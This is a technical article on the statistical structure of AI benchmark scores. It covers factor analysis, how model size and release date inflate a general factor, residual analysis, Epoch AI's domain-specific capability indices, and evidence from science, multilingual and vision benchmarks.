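| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, which are abstract puzzles |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Chemistry and biology questions from WMDP, the science subsets of GPQA, and FrontierMath |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro, which consist of long tasks |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ, ARC (AI2) and other older question-answering tests |

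The four-axis model predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-axis version did, with a gain of about 1,000 (± 33) on the developers' measure of predictive accuracy. Adding the ordering assumptions to a four-axis model improved it by only 107 (± 18). This is good evidence that one axis is too few for this table. It is weaker evidence about AI models alone, because the table includes people, whose scores a single axis fits especially badly. It also doesn't show that four is the right number. When the developers tried three axes with the same assumptions, the runs again split in two, but that may reflect the sparse data more than the number of abilities.

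Even the final model has two solutions. Six of the ten runs produced one, and the other four produced a second with the same axes but different positions for the human groups and 18 older or smaller AI models. Both solutions fit the scores equally well, but the choice between them affects a headline result. The best AI models are above the average person on Fluid Intelligence in the first solution and below in the second. The first may have appeared more often only because the calculation reaches it more easily, so the extra runs don't make it more likely to be true.

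The Legacy QA axis has a different problem, which is that no frontier model has a score on any of the eight benchmarks that define it most clearly. Only models from mid-2024 or earlier have scores on them, and most of those models already scored around 90%. Recent models' estimated positions on the axis come from the ordering assumptions. People's estimated position is above AI's, but this is almost no evidence about current systems, and the developers left the axis out of their forecasts. Running the old benchmarks on new models would be an inexpensive way to settle where those models stand.

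### Whether the counts mean anything

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* objects to using factor analysis to count AI capabilities. It argues that the method worked for human intelligence because the structure of human abilities is stable over time and psychologists spent decades assembling diverse tests, and that neither condition holds for AI.

Their objection about the models rests on the fact that factor analysis can detect an ability only if test-takers differ in it. If every model in a table can write grammatical English, or none can plan a month-long project, that ability explains none of the variation in scores and no factor will represent it. A planning factor may appear once some models learn to plan such projects, and may disappear once all of them have learned.

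The team also considers it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three capabilities and that their abilities are jagged, meaning impressive on some hard tasks and poor on some easy ones. This objection does rule out treating one factor as one ability, but both claims can be true if the factor count refers to differences between models. If all models are good at graduate science and bad at simple visual puzzles, they are all jagged in the same way, and a single factor could describe how they differ. The four-axis model illustrates this, since its developers needed extra axes once they added people, who have a different pattern of strengths.

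There is some evidence that the choice of tests hides dimensions. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor in ten standard benchmarks. They also gave ten models a set of tests adapted from neuropsychology. Scores on one of these, a visual pattern test, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though with so few models the true correlation could be as high as about 0.7. Across all the neuropsychological tests, the correlation was 0.86, so the general factor extends well beyond the ten benchmarks, though perhaps not to every kind of task.

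The general factor may be more stable than the objection suggests. Krakauer added models to a four-benchmark table in order of release, and no addition turned the first component by more than 0.57°. With GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark, adding DeepSeek V3 turned it by 6.4°. Even that angle is small, since two directions 6.4° apart have a similarity of 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. But the larger turn after adding a single benchmark fits the team's point about diversity. Both tables were also small, with at most 22 models each.

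The team instead defines the capabilities in advance. ADeLe has 18 dimensions, such as comprehension, attention and knowledge of particular sciences, with a written scale for how much of each a question demands. The researchers rate every question on these scales and work out how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises. This gives the model a profile that doesn't depend on which other models are in the table. For 15 models, the profiles predicted success on questions from unfamiliar tasks with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.85. AUROC is the probability that a question the model answers correctly has a higher predicted chance of success than one it gets wrong, so guessing would score 0.5.

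This removes the dependence on the population, but it doesn't determine how many dimensions there are, because the team chose the 18. The team reports that the initial list of capabilities makes little difference, as long as researchers then test which dimensions predict performance. Some of the 18 could be so closely correlated across models that a factor analysis would merge them.

Combining the two approaches could answer the objection. Researchers would use a list of capabilities such as ADeLe's to choose at least three benchmarks for each capability, including those that current benchmarks neglect. They would then test several generations of models on all the benchmarks under the same conditions and extract factors separately for each generation. If the number of factors and the loadings stayed the same, and the factors also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis, the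 number of factors would describe more than one particular set of models and tests. If the number kept rising as researchers added new kinds of benchmark, the one or two factors found in today's tables would mainly reflect how similar today's benchmarks are.

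## Model size and release date as causes of a single factor

Progress over time can produce a general factor even when skills are unrelated, as in the earlier example with two generations of models. Differences in model size can too. An analyst can estimate how much of the general factor comes from size or release date by removing that variable's effect and repeating the analysis. Interpreting the result is harder because newer and larger models really are more capable.

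### Two unrelated skills that correlate at 0.90

Suppose a model's scores on two benchmarks are

$$x_1 = t + s_1, \qquad x_2 = t + s_2$$

The trend $t$ depends only on the model's release date and is the same for both benchmarks. The skills $s_1$ and $s_2$, say mathematics and writing, are independent of each other and of the date. If each skill has a standard deviation of 1 and the trend has a standard deviation of $\sigma_t$, the scores correlate at

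$$r = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + 1}$$

In a table that covers many years, $\sigma_t$ might be 3, which gives a correlation of 9/10, or 0.90. If the analyst keeps only models released close together, so that $\sigma_t$ is 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. With ten such benchmarks, the first principal component explains 91% of the variance in the first table and 28% in the second, even though the skills are equally unrelated in both.

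Epoch AI warns that the range of model release dates affects its own correlations between benchmarks. Its time horizon data cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in nearly the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of how well models follow long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks. A higher correlation for the time horizon is therefore not evidence that it measures general capability better than Fiction.liveBench does. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* gives the same explanation for some of FrontierMath's high correlations.

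Release date alone can make two metrics agree closely. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a capability estimate for 757 models has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date. Two metrics that each correlate at 0.88 with date would correlate at about 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.77, with each other even if they had nothing else in common. *The Price of Intelligence* acknowledges that almost any competent measure of capability would pass checks based on such correlations.

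### How to adjust for size or date

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, regressed each standardised benchmark on release date:

$$z_{ij} = \beta_{0j} + \beta_{1j} d_i + a_{ij}$$

Here $d_i$ is the release date of model $i$, and the adjusted score $a_{ij}$ is how much better or worse the model did on benchmark $j$ than its date would predict. The analyst can also use the logarithm of the model's parameter count or training compute, or several of these variables together. The full check has four steps:

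1. Correct the score scale, since a straight-line regression on bunched percentages leaves part of the trend behind.
2. Regress every benchmark on size, compute or date, and standardise the adjusted scores.
3. Repeat the factor analysis on the adjusted scores, and separately on unadjusted scores within narrow release windows.
4. Compare the first factor's share of the variance across these analyses, using the same benchmarks, number of factors and rotation, and resample the models to see how uncertain each share is.

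Zhu shows that the regression subtracts a single pattern from the table of covariances:

$$\Sigma_a = \Sigma - \sigma_d^2\, b\, b^\top$$

where $b$ lists the benchmarks' slopes and $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the release dates. In the two-skill example, $\Sigma$ has variances of 10 and covariances of 9. Removing the trend subtracts 9 from every entry, which leaves variances of 1 and covariances of zero, so the correlation disappears. If the general factor had nothing to do with date, the subtraction would change nothing. Real tables fall in between: Zhu's first factor lost 24 percentage points of its share when each base model had one row, though the main analysis gave a smaller and very uncertain drop.

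A correlation that remains after adjusting for release date and model size isn't necessarily due to a general ability, because date and size only approximate the causes of higher scores. Suppose the shared cause in the two-skill example is the quality of a developer's training methods, and release date explains 80% of the variation in that quality. Adjusting for date reduces the variance from training quality from 9 to 1.8, but the correlation falls only from 0.90 to 1.8/2.8, or 0.64. An analyst could easily mistake this remaining correlation for evidence of a general ability, even though the skills are still unrelated.

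### Kearns's test with 4,395 models

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis published in February 2026, adjusted for model size in a much larger table. It covers 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard, with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The columns are 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. The leaderboard used the same software for every model, and Kearns dropped the 181 models with incomplete results, so the table has no empty cells. However, he did not remove near-copies. Ilić and Gignac had dropped most of the models on an earlier version of the leaderboard because they were near-copies, so Kearns's table probably holds much less independent information than 4,395 unrelated models would provide.

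The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to each subtask's scores against the logarithm of model size, subtracted the curve's predictions and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34.

Size therefore explains part of the positive correlation, but most of it remains. The curves explained between 12% of the variance (on a logic puzzle called Web of lies) and 52% (on Ruin names, a test of humorous wordplay). Parameter count also doesn't measure the amount or quality of the training data, so differences in training could account for some of the remaining correlation of 0.48.

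Kearns next fitted a standard five-factor model to the unadjusted scores. One factor dominated, accounting for 72% of the communal variance (the variance that the five factors explain together). It had the highest loading for 15 of the 19 subtasks, and model size explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on it. According to Kearns, the logarithm of model size also correlates at 0.70 with the comprehension factor that Burnell and colleagues found, and size explains 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. *AI Cartography* (2026) also reports a dominant general factor related to size.

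To separate size from ability, Kearns proposed what he calls the structured capabilities model. Each subtask score, after a correction for guessing and a logit transform, depends on several capabilities plus an error specific to the subtask. Capability $k$ of model $i$ is

$$f_{ik} = w_k \log n_i + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of parameters and $w_k$ is how strongly size raises that capability. The term $\varepsilon_{ik}$ allows two models of equal size to differ in ability.

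In this model the dominant factor was gone. The three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the communal variance, and Kearns concluded that the general factor had been an illusory stand-in for size. But the structured model differs from the standard one in two ways, since it adds size and also transforms the scores. Kearns fitted all four combinations:

| Scores | Size included | Largest factors' shares of communal variance | Misfit (RMSEA) |
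|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Raw | Yes | Not reported | 0.089 |
| Logit | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Logit | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

The logit transform alone produces almost the same split, and adding model size after that changes almost nothing, so the split is not evidence that the 72% factor was a proxy for size.

Kearns's three large factors are weak evidence against a general factor. Kearns's factor models allow the factors to correlate, and all three rise with the size of the AI model, so the correlations between them could reflect a general factor. Zhu used a different table of scores, measured the first factor's share of the variance before rotation, and found that a logit transform raised it.

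Kearns interprets the three factors as distinct capabilities that emerge at different model sizes. The factor that rises earliest covers simple counting and parsing, the next covers reasoning steps and sarcasm, and the last covers tracking changes over many steps. But all three could still be difficulty factors. The logit transform removes difficulty factors only if the questions within each subtask are about equally hard, which Kearns assumed for simplicity.

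Adding size improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, two measures that weigh fit against complexity. On the logit scores, the Akaike criterion fell from 222,038 to 218,743, where lower is better. But the version with size uses extra information about each AI model, so the improvement mainly shows that size helps predict scores.

### Predicting subtasks left out of the fit

Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities predict performance on new tasks. He left out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the missing subtask to learn how its scores relate to those capabilities, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. He compared these predictions with ones based on principal components, which Ruan and colleagues used in their observational scaling laws.

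The average squared error on the logit scale was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for model size alone. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637).

One subtask, which asks when a person could have visited a place, accounts for 70% of the gap. Without it, the averages are 0.89 and 0.99. The p-value comes from a test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same subtasks. A paired test on Kearns's published errors is more appropriate and gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

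Even if the structured model had clearly outperformed the components, that would not have shown that including size helps, because the two approaches also differ in other ways. The structured model uses common factors instead of components, and it estimates them from logit-transformed scores instead of raw ones. A fairer test would compare it with the same logit factor model without size. Kearns cautions that his model is observational and cannot support causal claims.

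### Removing the date trend

Krakauer adjusted for release date instead of size, using all 19 models and five benchmarks. A straight-line trend in release date explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in benchmark scores. After Krakauer removed this trend, all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

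Krakauer compares the average correlation of 0.71 after adjustment with 0.82 before it, but the 0.82 comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. For the five benchmarks in the adjusted table, a first component that explains 90% of the variance implies an average correlation of about 0.87 before adjustment. The adjustment therefore lowered the average by about 0.16, compared with 0.11 in Krakauer's comparison.

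Comparing only models from the same period avoids assuming the shape of the trend. With the same five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% for those released from April to September 2024. Each period had only seven models. If scores on the benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would explain more than 58% of the variance in only one in twenty such tables, so the benchmarks probably share something among models of similar age.

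Krakauer also attributes the fall from 92% to 77% to real specialisation, arguing that models within a period are too close in age for a trend to matter. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, and a longer period leaves more of the trend in the scores, so some of the fall may come from the difference in length. The later period's 77% matches the date-adjusted 77%, but this is less convincing than Krakauer suggests, because the earlier period's figure should have matched too if both methods simply removed the trend.

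Shorter release windows contain less of the trend but also fewer models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) split 53 models by release date at October 2024, into groups of 27 and 26, and repeated its analyses in each. Groups of that size give steadier correlations than a window of a few months would, but each covers a longer period and so contains more of the trend.

A narrow release window also doesn't remove the effect of size. Developers often release a large model and a much cheaper small one on the same day, and the large one usually wins on most benchmarks. If size contributes a standard deviation of 3 to every score within the window, two unrelated skills correlate at 0.90 again. The analyst should adjust for size within each window or compare only models of similar size. This is often impossible for leading commercial models because developers don't publish parameter counts.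 Price might serve as a rough substitute, though it also depends on competition and hardware.

### When adjustment removes real ability

A serious objection to all these adjustments is that they also remove real capability. Developers spend more on compute because it makes models more capable, so subtracting everything that rises with compute subtracts those gains too. Adjusting for release date has the same problem, since later models benefit from better data and algorithms. Zhu acknowledges that the part of the scores aligned with date contains real progress.

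Suppose that every benchmark depends on one real general ability. Compute contributes a standard deviation of 3 to this ability, other differences between developers contribute 1, and each benchmark score also has a part specific to that benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 10/11, or 0.91. Perfect adjustment for compute lowers the correlation to 0.50, even though the benchmarks still depend on the same general ability. If compute were the only source of differences in ability, the adjusted correlation would be zero, as it is for two unrelated skills that both improve with compute.

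If correlations between benchmarks fall sharply after adjusting for model size, compute or release date, then most of the differences between models along the general factor go together with those variables. The fall can't show that the factor is an illusion. Correlations that remain are more informative, provided the adjustment captured the trend well, because they mean that models that score higher than expected on one benchmark tend to do so on others.

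Kearns's structured model avoids part of the problem. It uses an AI model's size to help estimate each capability but does not subtract the effect of size from the result, so a large model's estimates still include the ability that comes from its size.

The right version depends on the question:

| Analysis | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All models, unadjusted | How well does one number summarise progress over the years? |
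| Adjusted for size or compute | Do models that do better than their scale predicts on one benchmark also do so on others? |
| Adjusted for date | Are models that are ahead of their time on one benchmark ahead on others? |
| A narrow release window | How well does one number distinguish the models available at a given time? |

Someone measuring the pace of AI progress should keep the trend in the data, because that is what they want to measure. A company choosing between current models needs data from a narrow window of release dates, as Zhu points out. The same index can work well for the first purpose and badly for the second. In the two-skill example, the average of the two scores has a 0.97 correlation with the trend across the wide range of dates, so it tracks progress well even though the example includes no general ability. Among models released close together, that correlation is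 only 0.58, and the average does not show which models are good at mathematics and which at writing.

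## Computing residuals, and what they show in science, multilingual and multimodal benchmarks

A general factor leaves part of every benchmark score unexplained. This part, called the residual, is partly noise, but some of it may come from an ability that only certain benchmarks test, such as knowledge of chemistry or Swahili, or the ability to read diagrams. Analysts look for such abilities in the residuals, which are much noisier than the scores.

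### From a score to a residual

For the ECI, the predicted score comes from the S-shaped curve instead of from multiplying the loading by the factor score. WeirdML's curve predicts 59% for a model with an ECI of 150, so if the model scores 70%, its residual is +11 percentage points.

A residual of 11 points is more unusual when the predicted score is near 0 or 100%, because scores vary less there. The analyst can correct for this by dividing each residual by the standard deviation that Epoch AI's noise formula gives at the predicted score. If $\sigma_b$, the benchmark's noise at a predicted score of 50%, is 10 points, a residual of 11 points is 1.1 standard deviations at a predicted score of 59%, and a shortfall of 11 points is 2.5 standard deviations at 95%.

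However, Epoch AI estimates $\sigma_b$ from the same scores, so any variation the single capability number doesn't explain counts as noise. A benchmark on which many models specialise gets a large $\sigma_b$, which makes their residuals look ordinary. Comparing residuals with the variation between repeated runs of the same model avoids this problem.

The analyst should also exclude the benchmarks being tested from the general factor. Suppose a model is average on two mathematics benchmarks and one standard deviation above average on two science benchmarks. If the general factor is the plain average of all four, the model scores +0.5 on it. Its residuals are then +0.5 on science and −0.5 on mathematics, which halves its apparent strength in science and makes it look weak in mathematics. Without the science benchmarks, the factor score is 0 and both science residuals are +1.

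The next step is to test whether residuals on related benchmarks are correlated. If residuals were independent noise, a model's residuals on five science benchmarks would all have the same sign one time in 16. For a stronger test, the analyst correlates the science residuals with one another across every model in the table, then checks whether their average correlation is higher than in randomly chosen groups of five benchmarks.

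A bifactor model does this in one step. *AI Cartography* gives a version for individual questions:

$$y_{ikj} = \lambda^{(g)}_{kj}\, g_i + \lambda^{(s)}_{kj}\, s_{ik} + \epsilon_{ikj}$$

Here $y_{ikj}$ is the result of model $i$ on question $j$ of benchmark $k$, $g_i$ is the model's position on the general factor, and $s_{ik}$ is its position on a factor that affects only benchmark $k$. To test whether a whole domain such as science has its own factor, the analyst would let one specific factor cover all the science benchmarks and see whether the fit improves. The model assumes that the specific factors are uncorrelated with the general one, which *AI Cartography* describes as unlikely for real capabilities.

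### Why residuals are noisy

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that is not measurement error. Suppose a science score and a general score each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.90, correlate at 0.80, and have independent errors. The variance of their difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.80, or 0.40. Subtracting removes most of what the two scores share, but their error variances add up to 0.10 + 0.10, or 0.20. Half of the variance in the difference is therefore error, so the difference has a reliability of only 0.50.

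If both measures have reliability $\rho$ and they correlate at $r$, the reliability of the difference is

$$\frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

If the same two measures have a correlation of 0.85, it falls to 0.33. The better the general factor predicts a benchmark, the less informative the residual is.

With a reliability of 0.50, the best estimate of a model's true science advantage is half the observed advantage, and a second measurement would correlate with the first at only 0.50. Subtracting the predicted science score (0.80 times the general score) instead of the whole general score raises the reliability slightly, to 0.54. Averaging two independent measurements of each score helps more, because it halves the error variance and raises the reliability to 0.67.

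In real benchmark tables, the first factor leaves little variance for residual factors to explain. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks. If those scores had a reliability of 0.90, error would account for 10 of the remaining 25 percentage points. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a first factor that explained almost 70% of the variance in another table. Parallel analysis of that table kept up to three components, so part of the remaining variance was larger than random data would produce.

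Residuals are often about as large as the score differences between test set-ups. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted a model's other published scores from five benchmarks with a median error of 3.9 points. They also note that changing the evaluation software can move a score by more than 5 points. Such software effects may not average out. If all the multilingual scores come from one leaderboard whose software suits some models better than others, those models' multilingual residuals will shift together for reasons unrelated to language.

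### Checking a pattern of residuals

Bootstrapping over benchmarks shows whether a pattern depends on one test. The analyst draws benchmarks from the domain at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, then recalculates the average residual. Repeating this many times gives a range of averages. If a model's advantage in science disappears whenever one benchmark is missing from the sample, the advantage may be specific to that benchmark.

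The bootstrap can only reuse existing benchmarks, so a new benchmark that tests the same ability is a better check. It should come from different creators and preferably use a different format. If five multiple-choice science tests suggest that a model is strong in science, a sixth multiple-choice test can't show whether the model is good at science or at multiple choice.

Analysts also have to correct for the number of comparisons. With 40 models and three domains there are 120 average residuals, and about six will be more than two standard deviations from zero by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by 120, which raises the cutoff to about 3.5 standard deviations. These cutoffs assume that residuals follow a normal distribution, but three of the four tests that Ho and colleagues ran on the residuals from their one-number model rejected that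 assumption. Comparing a domain with random groups of benchmarks is safer because it doesn't require a normal distribution.

### Epoch AI's domain-specific indices

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which express residuals in ECI points. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the calculation for the first two:

1. Fit the general ECI to all benchmarks, which gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope.
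2. Select the benchmarks in one domain. They are a subset of those in the general index, and a model needs scores on at least two of them.
3. Hold the difficulties and slopes fixed, and find the capability that best fits the model's scores in that domain. This step uses the index's older least-squares method.
4. Rescale the results to the general index's two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.
5. Repeat the fit with about 1,000 plausible sets of difficulties and slopes and, for each set, ten bootstrap samples of the model's domain scores. The middle 90% of the 10,000 results is the uncertainty interval.

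Suppose two mathematics benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, with difficulties of 150 and 160. A model with a general ECI of 155 should score 62% and 38%. If it scores 73% and 50%, its residuals are +11 and +12 points. Its Math ECI is 160, because 73% and 50% are the scores expected at an ECI of 160.

A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but less well on other benchmarks. The general index includes the mathematics scores, so the model's level on everything else must be below 155. If mathematics had a third of the weight, that level would be about 152.5, and the gap between mathematics and everything else would be 7.5 points instead of 5. Epoch AI points out that a very specialised model can have a low general ECI even though it is highly capable in its own field.

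The two anchor models have no gap in any domain, because rescaling always sets them to 130 and 150. This can distort other models' gaps. If GPT-5, the upper anchor, performed on mathematics like a model at 154, rescaling would compress the whole scale, and a model whose mathematics scores implied 160 would get a Math ECI of 155. If that model's general ECI were also 155, its advantage in mathematics would disappear. Rescaling also makes the indices unsuitable for comparing long-run progress between domains.

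The minimum of two benchmarks is low. A bootstrap sample drawn from two benchmarks has a 50% chance of containing the same one twice, so the interval mostly reflects how far apart the two results are. If they happen to agree, the interval will be narrow, even though two more benchmarks might have produced a different result.

The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so for the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI first adds 34 of them to the general set and fits all the benchmarks jointly with the older method. It then holds the resulting difficulties and slopes fixed and refits each model's capability on the cybersecurity scores. It uses 200 bootstrap sets of benchmark parameters instead of 1,000, so the intervals come from 2,000 refits.

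Some models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but too few other scores for a general ECI. For the rest, Epoch AI shows the Cyber ECI, which comes from a joint fit with 34 extra benchmarks, beside the published general ECI, which comes from a fit without them. The joint fit may also be older. Part of a gap between the two scores can therefore come from differences between the fits.

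### How well one number predicts scores

To measure how well their one-number model predicts scores on each benchmark, Ho and colleagues calculated $R^2$, the share of the variance in actual scores that the predictions explain. It averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 points, the typical prediction error is about 13 points when $R^2$ is 0.71 and 11 points when it is 0.81.

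Both averages are lower than the 86% for the whole table. The whole-table figure also credits the model for predicting that scores are lower on hard benchmarks than on easy ones, which doesn't measure differences between AI models. The model may predict scores more accurately on benchmarks with more scores partly because those benchmarks have more influence on the fit. The researchers calculated the averages from scores they had used to fit the model, so accuracy on new scores would probably be lower.

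The most interesting prediction errors are on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can recognise places from images and gives credit for naming the right country. Ho and colleagues found that Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks, which combine text with images or other media.

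GeoBench alone can't show whether Gemini models did better than predicted because of perception or knowledge, since naming the country in a photograph requires both seeing the details and knowing what roads, signs and plants look like around the world. Better-than-predicted scores on a written geography quiz would point to knowledge, while better-than-predicted scores on reading blurred text or counting objects would point to perception.

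### Science: recall and problem solving

Science benchmarks range from questions about single facts to problems that take a researcher hours. If recall and problem solving were separate abilities, some models would do better than predicted on the factual questions and worse on the hard problems, and others the reverse.

Factor analyses give conflicting results. Maimon and colleagues found that GPQA belongs to a factor for graduate-level reasoning, which they attribute to its physics derivations. TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, belongs to a factor for understanding long documents. This resembles a split between reasoning and recall, but the researchers say the main challenge in TriviaQA was extracting evidence from text, so it is not a clean test of recall.

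*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts factual and research-level questions on one axis, including FrontierMath and WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, which test knowledge relevant to dangerous weapons. The developers think this axis mainly reflects breadth of recall. On WMDP's chemistry questions, experts in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. But because the table of scores includes people, the axis may mainly separate people from models and hide a smaller split among the models.

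Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide more detailed evidence in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They ran models on ten science benchmarks with the same software, which removes one common source of false residuals. GPQA correlated closely with SuperGPQA, a larger test of the same kind. SciRIFF and SciEval, which include questions that require written answers, correlated less with the multiple-choice tests. The answer format could explain this difference as easily as the scientific content.

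Some models of similar overall level had clearly different profiles. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within one point of each other on GPQA, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. Yet o3 did better on LabBench, which tests practical biology research skills, and was more than 10 points behind on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems in mathematics and physics. A single overall score can't predict both results. But comparing two models doesn't show whether the difference is between recall and problem solving, between biology and physics, or something narrower.

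Li and colleagues also tried to isolate reasoning by selecting 1,260 questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low reasoning effort and right at high effort. GPT-5 scored 3.0 points higher at high effort than at low effort on the full set, and 12.2 points higher on the selected questions. Some of the high-effort successes used to select questions must have been lucky, which exaggerates the gap for o3-mini and o4-mini. Luck in the selection can't explain the wider gap for GPT-5, because GPT-5 wasn't used to select the questions. People who examined a sample of wrong answers attributed 90% of them to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

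In another experiment, the researchers extracted relevant facts from a stronger model's reasoning and added them to the questions. Ordinary models given these facts did at least 10% better than reasoning-trained versions of the same models without them. Missing knowledge was therefore a major obstacle for the ordinary models, though choosing the relevant facts is part of solving a problem, so the added facts may have supplied some reasoning too. Facts extracted from a reasoning-trained model also helped the original model when they were already part of its knowledge, which suggests that reasoning helps a model recall what it has learned. If so, knowledge and reasoning would rise together across models and be hard to separate in a factor analysis.

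Paired questions are a cleaner design. *IsoSci* (2026) matches problems from different sciences that have the same logical structure but need different knowledge. If a model solves the physics version and fails the chemistry version, the logical structure can't be the reason. *IsoSci* also cites a study by Thapa and colleagues, who used a trained classifier that labeled only 32.8% of biomedical questions as requiring several steps of reasoning. Models did consistently worse on those questions than on the rest.

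These experiments show that science benchmarks mix recall with problem solving. A residual factor would appear only if some models were consistently better at recall and others at problem solving. Researchers could test this directly by running many models on paired questions and entering the recall and problem-solving scores as separate columns.

### Languages

Models usually do worse in languages with little training text, but this doesn't create a residual factor by itself. If every model loses 10 points when the questions are in Swahili, the benchmark's difficulty already accounts for the loss. A language factor requires some models to lose much more than others of the same general level. A resource-level factor also requires the models that lose unusually little in Swahili to lose unusually little in other languages with little training text.

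*DEPART* (2026) separates these effects using a variance decomposition rather than a factor analysis. It estimates how much harder a language is for all models, how much a particular model gains or loses in that language, and how the language's effect varies between benchmarks. After the analysis accounted for the language's interactions with models and benchmarks, the remaining differences between languages had a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. In simpler versions of the analysis it was 2.1 to 3.5 points, because effects specific to certain models or benchmarks were counted as effects of the language.

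For comparison, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly on a 250-question test has a sampling error of about 3 points. An effect of 1.7 points can therefore be detected only by averaging over many models and benchmarks. *DEPART* also warns against combining multilingual reasoning benchmarks into one score, because a language's disadvantage varies between benchmarks. That variation makes a single multilingual factor less plausible, though a factor for each type of task remains possible.

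*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) comes closer to the correlations a factor analyst would use. It groups languages by how similar their model rankings are. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, the European languages form a tight group, and Telugu and Swahili are the most isolated. Comparing languages by the difficulty of individual questions produces similar groups.

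This fits a resource-level factor, but there are at least two other explanations. Weak models may all score near zero in Telugu and Swahili, which would lower those languages' correlations with the rest, as happens with a difficulty factor. Telugu and Swahili scores may also have little in common with each other because each depends on its own training data, not on a factor shared by low-resource languages.

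The pattern also changes with the benchmark. On MMLU, German and Chinese are nearest neighbours, and Swahili groups with the European languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* suggests that the distribution of training data may matter more on MMLU than the difficulty of the questions. A general resource-level factor should have isolated Swahili on both benchmarks, so these results count against such a factor, although they don't rule out smaller language-specific effects.

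An analyst could test for a resource-level factor by giving models translations of the same questions, predicting each model's score in each language from its scores in the others, and correlating the residuals. If the factor exists, the residuals for low-resource languages from different families would correlate positively on more than one benchmark.

### Images and video

To answer a question about an image, a model must perceive what is there and then reason about it. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that visual reasoning comes mainly from training on text, before the model has seen any images. Perception depends more on the image encoder and on later training with images and instructions.

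Removing perception examples from the later training caused the largest drops on tests of reading text and charts and on general questions about images. Removing reasoning examples had only a small effect on perception tasks and a modest one on tests that needed knowledge or closer visual analysis. These selective effects come from an intervention, so they are stronger evidence of separate abilities than a correlation would be. They also suggest that perception benchmarks should have large residuals from a general factor based on text, while visual reasoning benchmarks should largely follow it.

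Correlations between models are consistent with this. *DatBench* (2026) compared 26 vision-language models and found trade-offs between general reasoning and specialised visual tasks. The models had 1 to 10 billion parameters, and this limited range probably weakened the general factor and made the trade-offs easier to see. Larger models might be better at both.

*DatBench* also found that models can often guess the answers to visual mathematics and spatial reasoning questions from the text alone. A benchmark with many such questions partly measures language ability. Its scores will follow the general factor more closely, and a weakness in perception will leave a smaller residual. Analysts should therefore run each visual benchmark without the images and remove the questions that models can still answer.

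*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts the Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT) on the same axis as ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, even though VPCT shows pictures of simple physical situations. This also suggests that the axis reflects a kind of reasoning rather than the use of images.

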